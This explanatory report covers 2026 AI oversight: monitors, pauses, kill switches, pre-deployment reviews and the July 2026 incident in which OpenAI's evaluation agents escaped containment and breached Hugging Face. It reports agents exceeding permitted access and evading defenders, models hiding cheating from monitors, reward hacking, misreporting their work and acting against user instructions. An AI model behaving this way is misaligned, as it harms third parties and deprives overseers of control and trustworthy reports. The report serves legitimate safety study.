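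Resuming a paused run is also risky. Chen and colleagues warn that even a short delay can lead an agent to act on a system that has changed since the agent checked it. Suppose an agent confirms that a folder contains only temporary files and decides to delete it. The monitor pauses the run for an hour, and in that time someone saves a report in the folder. If the agent resumes at the next step, it deletes the report. To restart safely, the agent therefore has to repeat any checks that its next action depends on. It may also need to ask for the user's approval again if the facts behind that approval have changed.

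*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, argues that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work well for agents. Someone has to think of an emergency stop's trigger in advance, which is difficult if the agent works in unfamiliar situations. A monitor that looks for general signs of evasion needs less foresight than a list of forbidden events, although it can still miss a new kind of failure. A rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and there may not be one after an irreversible action.

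The Act nevertheless requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents do not count as high-risk, and that the Act does not clearly require companies using a system to implement its maker's oversight measures. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

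### Idle time and lost context

Most of the time lost to a false alarm is spent waiting for the user. Suppose a developer starts an eight-hour run at 10 p.m. and expects the result at 6 a.m. The monitor pauses the run by mistake at 11 p.m., and the developer sees the alert at 8 a.m. Dismissing it takes a minute, but the run finishes at 3 p.m., nine hours late. A colleague on night duty could save most of that time, but would have to be paid and would know less about the task.

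False alarms also become more likely as runs get longer. If the monitor has a 2% chance of pausing a harmless run in any given hour, it will interrupt about 15% of eight-hour runs and 62% of 48-hour runs. A false positive rate that is fine for short runs can therefore make a monitor very annoying for the long runs it is meant to protect. This may be why OpenAI kept tuning its safeguards after it restored access.

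A pause can lead to a loss of context as well as time. The user has to work out what the agent was doing and why, hours after they last thought about it. The agent may also lose information if its record is too long to reload in full and the software restarts it from a summary. A summary might include the goal but omit a restriction such as "post only to Slack", so the software should reload the original instructions word for word. Neither OpenAI nor Chen and colleagues give a figure for how much work is lost through such pauses. Gardhouse and colleagues note that close oversight can be expensive and can take away an agent's main selling point, its ability to work without supervision.

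## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: warnings, response times and a 30-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI began stopping the test runs six days after the attack ended. The agents ran without the automated review that OpenAI uses in its products, so stopping them depended on people noticing the problem and acting on it. Both companies have since published timelines showing how much time people had at each point and what they decided.

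Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Times are in UTC, and the last column shows time relative to 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | Event or decision | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal server | 60 days before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at about this time | 45 days before |
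| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 days before |
| 4–5 July | The server fails, and responders take it offline | 5–6 days before |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations | 4 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face | The breach |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers | 11 hours after |
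| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action of the attack | 2 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert | 8 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the runs | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 9 days after |

### Warnings before the attack

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

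The alert of 27 June was a better chance. A security tool reported unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the hacking evaluation. They also found that agents were using the shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the setting may have misled them. A hacking evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff could easily have thought that tracing the alert to the evaluation explained it.

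The breach was still two weeks away, so almost any response time would have met the timing condition. But stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach, because many other runs used the same server.

A week later, OpenAI did briefly stop its hacking evaluations. Heavy use by the agents brought the server down late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next evening, found signs that someone had taken control of the server, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board.

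OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, and 16 hours later they had a new message board. The stop achieved little because OpenAI used it to repair the server and close the routes it knew about, and had not yet recognised that the agents' own behaviour was the problem.

### Thirteen hours on a weekend

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peaked at 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, an average of one action every 11 seconds.

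The agents ran their first command at 16:07 that afternoon. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker (a single program on Hugging Face's servers) to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run together). Preventing this meant detecting the attack, deciding what to do and stopping it between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday morning.

Hugging Face took longer to detect and stop the attack. Its timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, ends at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the breach. It is less clear how much of that time went to detecting the attack and how much to stopping it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it noticed on the first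 day. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Sunday or Monday.

Stopping the breach was hard in any case. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that whenever defenders closed one path, the agent rebuilt its access by another. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI did not know they were there.

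Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

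After the attack ended, OpenAI took a week to connect it with its own agents. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own alert. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

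### The response on 19 July

By 19 July, agents in later runs were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The alert that began OpenAI's response came at 12:03 and concerned these attacks, not Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

In the meantime, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a protected store at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. The first of these events came two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so the response would have had to be about twice as fast to prevent all three.

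The first stops also left much of the model's other work running. OpenAI reported that all runs of that model family were shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It then found another snapshot from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first stop.

### Seeing, understanding and stopping

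OpenAI lost time in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The agents were on the internet for eleven and a half days, from 8 to 19 July, without OpenAI noticing, until an alert led to their discovery. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and not on these evaluations. Wider monitoring addresses this failure, and a hold on risky actions would have given the monitors more time to work.

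In May, June and early July, people saw the signs but did not understand them. A hold would have helped little, since the responders of 27 June already had two weeks. They needed to know what the May team had seen, and they needed a rule that treated unauthorised cooperation between agents as serious in itself. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's summary, published the same day, says they "should have". OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

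On 19 July, responders knew something was wrong but were slow to stop it. OpenAI's report does not break down the five and a half hours, so responders may have spent some of that time investigating. But the company was still developing a tool to find and halt all runs of a given type at once. Without one, responders have to track down each run separately.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new rule on 18 August. It has two time limits:

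- The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds concerning activity.
- For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Together, these give a rough upper limit on the response time:

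time until the monitor finds the problem + 30 minutes + 30 minutes + stopping time

The first term matters because neither limit starts when the agent begins to misbehave. In its most advanced training runs, OpenAI checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which reports on a post OpenAI published on 29 October. A turn can be long, so the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With that interval, the worst case would be about an hour and a half plus the stopping time.

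That would have been fast enough for the main events in July. The spread through Hugging Face's clusters took nearly 13 hours. On 19 July, even if notification had taken the full 30 minutes after the alert, the teams would have had to pause the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

However, the agent keeps working while people investigate, so the rule is not a hold. At the pace of 11 July, the agents would take about 160 actions in the second half hour alone. If one of those actions publishes a confidential file, the teams can meet their deadline and still be too late to prevent the leak.

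### Why the default matters

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. The new rule reverses that default for severe alerts, which now lead to a pause unless somebody makes a strong enough case for continuing. The responders on 27 June could not have shown that their alert was false, because the agents were misusing the server. They would therefore have been expected to pause if the system had rated the alert as severe.

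The default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company receives 100 severe alerts, of which five are real. After 30 minutes, responders have confirmed one real alert and dismissed 40 false ones. They are still unsure about the other 59, four of which are real.

| Default for unclear alerts | Runs paused | Paused unnecessarily | Real incidents that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 0 | 4 |
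| Stop | 60 | 55 | 0 |

In this example, stopping by default interrupts four more real incidents but causes 55 unnecessary pauses, or about 14 for each incident. It is the better default if letting a real incident continue costs more than 14 times as much as an unnecessary pause. A pause that leaves 10,000 chips idle for four hours at $3 per chip per hour costs $120,000, so the break-even loss is about $1.65 million per incident. A break-in at another company could easily cost more than that, but a model cheating on a harmless test would not, which is a good reason to apply the rule only to the most severe alerts.

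These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published a false positive rate for its severe alerts or the cost of a pause. According to NDTV Profit, the company sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automatic screen to a closer review. This should let OpenAI estimate how much the first screen misses, but the article includes no result.

Frequent false alarms could tire responders, much as approval prompts tire developers. The rule also adds some pressure to dismiss alerts, since the only way to avoid a pause is to declare the alert false within half an hour, and the research teams that want the run to finish help make that decision. The word "conclusively" sets a high standard, but that standard works only if somebody later checks how often the teams dismissed real alerts.

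### When nobody answers

The August version of the rule relied on people to pause the activity, so a run would continue if they slept through the page. OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

OpenAI has since reported progress on both deciding to stop a run and stopping it. By late October, some critical alerts could pause a run automatically while people investigated, so in those cases the run no longer continued for half an hour. In its later announcements, as reported by the press, OpenAI has not said whether it now has a separate timeout that ends a run when nobody answers.

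OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every job receives an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model confirms that the number is still valid. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by cancelling its number, and the model then produces nothing more for it. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions so that it doesn't have to contact Control Room every time. Stored settings cause the same kind of lag in an ordinary off switch. OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate Control Room's delay.

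Control Room also refuses all requests by default if it fails, so an attacker cannot keep an agent running by disabling it. But an ordinary fault can also halt a great deal of research at once. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, this default already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

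A 35-second stop is much faster than the response in July, but it covers only the last part of the process. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a system has decided to stop the job. Other programs in the job may also keep running, although they can get no more output from the model. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many stops followed false alerts.

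### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In the October post, it reports that when it replayed the recorded behaviour, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as saying responders could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services".

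That last claim fits poorly with OpenAI's own timeline. An alert 30 to 40 hours before the breach would have come no earlier than midday on 9 July. The agents had been on the internet since the start of 8 July, and at 08:30 on 9 July they ran code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. The alert would have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late for that customer, unless OpenAI is counting from an earlier escape.

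The replay also tests only whether the monitor would have detected the problem, and can't show how staff would have responded. In June, OpenAI had two weeks' notice from a real alert and let the run continue. An extra page to staff on 9 July would have helped only if they had reacted differently, which is what the 30-minute rule is for.

Like OpenAI's replay test of its trajectory monitor, this test used only known failures. OpenAI had also used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success on the same records is unsurprising.

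The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which made their reasoning easy to monitor, but later agents may not. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating while concealing it in their reasoning, and it worries that penalising agents for what the monitor finds would teach them to hide more. It therefore leaves an agent's training score unchanged when a monitor flags the agent's behaviour. This probably helps keep the reasoning honest, but an agent can still earn a reward for the behaviour that set off the alert.

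Outsiders have checked only part of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the warnings of May and June, the restart decision and the response from 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was an adviser to OpenAI.

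### The incident of 20 September

A live incident provides better evidence. On 20 September, a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it within 18. In July, it took eleven and a half days for a person to start looking at the evidence.

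The monitor ran in parallel with the agent's work, so it could not prevent the first contact. Neither NDTV Profit nor The Tribune reports when the run stopped, so their coverage does not show how long it took to decide to stop the run and then stop it. Those two steps took hours on 19 July. OpenAI afterwards paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

The figures come from OpenAI and describe one success. They show that the new monitoring can work quickly on a real run, but not how often it misses an escape, since OpenAI could report detection times only for incidents it had detected. If the monitor had missed another escape that month, OpenAI might first have learned of it from a complaint by the owner of the affected computer.

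## Waiting periods before a model is used or trained further

A company can hold back a whole model as well as its individual actions. The July agents were running in a test, so a review that only decides whether to release a model to customers would not have stopped them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added earlier checks.

### From training to release

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. During reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task, with its tools and scoring rules, is a training environment. Developers save snapshots of the model throughout training, and when one seems good enough, the company's staff start using it for their own work. The company may later release it to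 customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies on isolation and monitoring, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

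A checkpoint just before release protects customers, but it does not cover earlier use by staff, who may have been using the model for weeks on computers that hold the company's secrets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous abilities, therefore requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

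### A day of tests for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. It changed this practice in February 2026 because Claude Mythos Preview looked much more capable than earlier models. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a new 24-hour review before wide internal use. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, would act against it from inside the company's own systems.

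For those 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of Claude Code and similar internal tools, and only a small group of testers could use it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour in many scenarios, plus a version that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested
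- tests of its ability to evade safeguards, and checks for deliberately poor performance on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how well it reasons without writing anything down, since a monitor can't read unwritten reasoning
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in training environments
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys.

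The team found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got access to the model on 24 February.

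### What the day missed

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a particular evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation in the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

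Anthropic says that the 24-hour review caught none of the most concerning behaviours, and that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Part of the explanation is how rare the behaviours were. If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Testers need about 3 ÷ *r* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where *r* is the fraction of runs in which it occurs. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, that is about 30,000 runs.

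Long sessions are harder to test in a short waiting period. Only three eight-hour sessions fit into a day one after another, so completing 300,000 in a day would require running 100,000 at once. A day of testing can't reveal a failure that first appears after 30 hours. Anthropic was most worried about long sessions and concedes that it did not test them enough. Its automated auditor also struggles to imitate very long sessions convincingly, and more time alone would not fix that.

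A small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work the model will be used for across the company, but giving more people access defeats the purpose of holding the model back. Anthropic also says the short deadline encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. Opening access in stages and monitoring each one would ease the conflict, though the first users would still face some of the risk.

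More time might not have settled the question either. While monitoring training, Anthropic had already found loosely similar cheating but could not tell whether the model would behave that way in real use.

The review ended in a recommendation to proceed, so it is hard to credit it with preventing anything. Anthropic still considers it worthwhile and has promised to repeat it for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot and more tests inside the tools staff actually use. According to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model for extra testing and better monitoring. The article doesn't name the model or give the length of the delay, so this may not have been the same kind of review.

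OpenAI introduced a comparable checkpoint for Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, since its long-running model had failed in internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

### Checkpoints inside training

A model can develop dangerous abilities long before anyone decides to deploy it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies typically schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development.

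The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for testing a model for dangerous abilities at least every time its "effective compute" doubled. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

Suppose a training run uses the same amount of compute each day and has its first test after one day. If each doubling of total compute triggers another test, the next tests fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Nobody has to argue for these tests, but the last gap between them is 32 days, half of the whole run, and comes when the model is most capable. A developer could add tests on set dates to fill that gap.

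The right interval between tests also depends on how suddenly abilities appear. Language models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt emerged over roughly a fivefold increase in compute. Testing at every doubling of compute would give at least two tests during such an increase, while testing at every tenfold increase could give none.

The main pauses of 2026 did not follow a compute schedule. Incidents, test results and quality problems prompted most of them.

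| When | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | RL on the latest models it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | No end date given; still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Anthropic | RL in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
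| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next advanced model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI began its pauses after the July incident by stopping its advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI gave a second reason on 7 August, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the safeguards were in place.

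During the two-week RL pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. The largest run was paused with no end date while OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to check their behaviour and the safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. That order makes sense because stopping safety research as well would waste some of the time gained by pausing.

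### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic's April freeze dealt with the training tasks. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, known as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Some training runs had also accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

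A warning had come in February, during Mythos Preview's training, when the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a snapshot from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments. In this case a rollback could fully undo the damage, because it was confined to weights that Anthropic controlled.

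For about a month from April, Anthropic blocked all changes to its production environments while it rebuilt the software behind them. Teams used the time to test and repair their own environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

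In some cases, the automated monitors correctly flagged a flawed environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

An experiment supports the effort. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour. But because it deliberately concentrated them, it doesn't show how much harm they would do in a normal training mix,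 where a tenth of the environments are flawed. Some flaws also remained after the freeze, and Anthropic suspects that they contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a checkpoint for all of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

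A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, much as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for severe alerts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would clean up tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit above which the training run may not continue. Severe alerts would page someone and pause the run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model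 that passes would still need separate reviews before staff or customers use it.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. An aircraft engineer can test a known part to destruction, but a training run changes the model that the safety case describes. A safety case written on the first day may be wrong by the thirtieth, which is a reason to repeat the review during the run.

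In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) rejects safety cases as the main way to control the pace of AI for now, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland expects that deciding which models to block would unavoidably involve disputed judgement calls. Another reason to prefer compute limits is that compute is easier to measure than safety. But a compute limit slows careful and careless developers equally, and a company that stays within it can still train a badly behaved model.

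### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

AI models now do part of the work of developing their successors, so one fast improvement can help produce the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing this loop with a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period.

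Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed pretraining of its next advanced model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve alignment and protect its model weights.

Lifland estimated how much each measure would delay AI that could fully automate AI research, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

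| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this modelled figure is slightly too low. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during those weeks, so much of the progress does too. Unlike this one-off delay, a waiting period recurs with each new model and makes researchers use an older one in the meantime.

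These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs. The estimate for the longer waiting period assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. The AI Futures Project itself wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and considers 60 to 90 days too short.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that its new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not published a figure. At $3 per chip per hour, leaving 10,000 chips completely idle for two weeks would cost about $10 million. But a company can use many of them for evaluations, smaller experiments or customers, so delayed results may be a bigger loss than wasted electricity and hardware.

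In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. In November, Mathur reports, the company began moving over 100 more employees to safety projects.

Developers sometimes delay or cancel a model's release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go beyond what the user had authorised. The September training pause did not cover this model, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model, with more RL, for later versions, so it may recover much of its investment.

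A delay hurts a company's competitive position more when its rivals are close behind. Mathur reports that the leading US companies are often a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI complains that it paused training in September without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

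### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

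The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly argues that a leading company has more power to move the industry towards better practices, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

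Critics think Anthropic dropped its promise when keeping it became expensive. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already raised the same concern in 2025. It accused the company of releasing Claude 4 Opus without first defining the next level of safeguards in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that it had revised its system of levels in 2024 and that the original commitment was out of date.

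The critics have a strong point about incentives. A company with a comfortable lead risks little by pausing, so a pledge matters most when rivals are close behind, and the new condition removes the pledge in that situation. However, Anthropic paused some RL in August and delayed pretraining in November without being bound by the old pledge. Those decisions suggest it is still willing to slow down, but outsiders can no longer rely on it to do so.

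### A fixed period or an open-ended review

One objection to a fixed waiting period is that its length is arbitrary. Twenty-four hours was too short to find Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, but more than enough for some simpler tests. Sixty days could be far too long for a slightly improved model and too short for a very different one.

The number can have a basis, however. If testers can complete *m* independent runs a day, the number of days needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with rate *r* is about

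3 ÷ (*r* × *m*).

At 5,000 runs a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes six days to find. If the monitor misses half of the cases, it takes 12 days. A company can use this calculation to say what a given waiting period is long enough to detect, though it doesn't cover failures that the tests cannot reproduce.

The usual argument for a fixed period is that people cut open-ended reviews short. Each extra day causes a visible delay for an uncertain benefit, and reviewers have to justify it to colleagues who want the model. A fixed period means they don't have to justify each day separately. This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI's open-ended hold on its largest run lasted longer than its two-week pause, and Anthropic's engineers stayed on security work until their teams met the exit criteria.

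A company can combine the two by ending the wait only when a minimum period has passed and the model has passed its tests. Anthropic's pretraining delay works roughly this way, since UA.News reports that it may last beyond January if the safety work has not produced adequate results. Similarly, Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen the wait. The minimum period protects reviewers from pressure to finish early, but they can still make the wrong decision, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

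## Proposed delays and circuit breakers for networks of AI agents

A company can enforce a delay on a model it controls, but nobody controls a whole network of agents that belong to different owners and trade with, instruct or copy one another. Researchers have proposed delays and circuit breakers for such networks, but these remain largely untested. Some blockchain systems already delay actions, and their failures show what can go wrong.

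### How a fault spreads

Agents can destabilise a market just by trading in it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes an energy market in which many households use shopping agents. When one seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all switch to it at once. The surge in demand makes the seller raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. The market swings back and forth even though every agent does what its owner wants. Sellers' agents can also destabilise a market, as in the simulated marketplace of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), where they undercut one another until they were selling below cost.

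Faults also spread through messages between agents. An early error can reinforce itself as agents repeat it, according to *CASPIAN* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such cascades. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive but hostile agent cut the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. Agents that never communicate may still depend on the same online tool, so one bad update can reach dozens of unconnected organisations within hours.

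*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a branching process, a type of model also used for epidemics, to show when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. The basic idea needs only three quantities. Suppose a faulty agent sends *c* instructions an hour, a share *p* of them make the recipient faulty too, and the agent runs for *T* hours before someone stops it. On average, it passes the fault to

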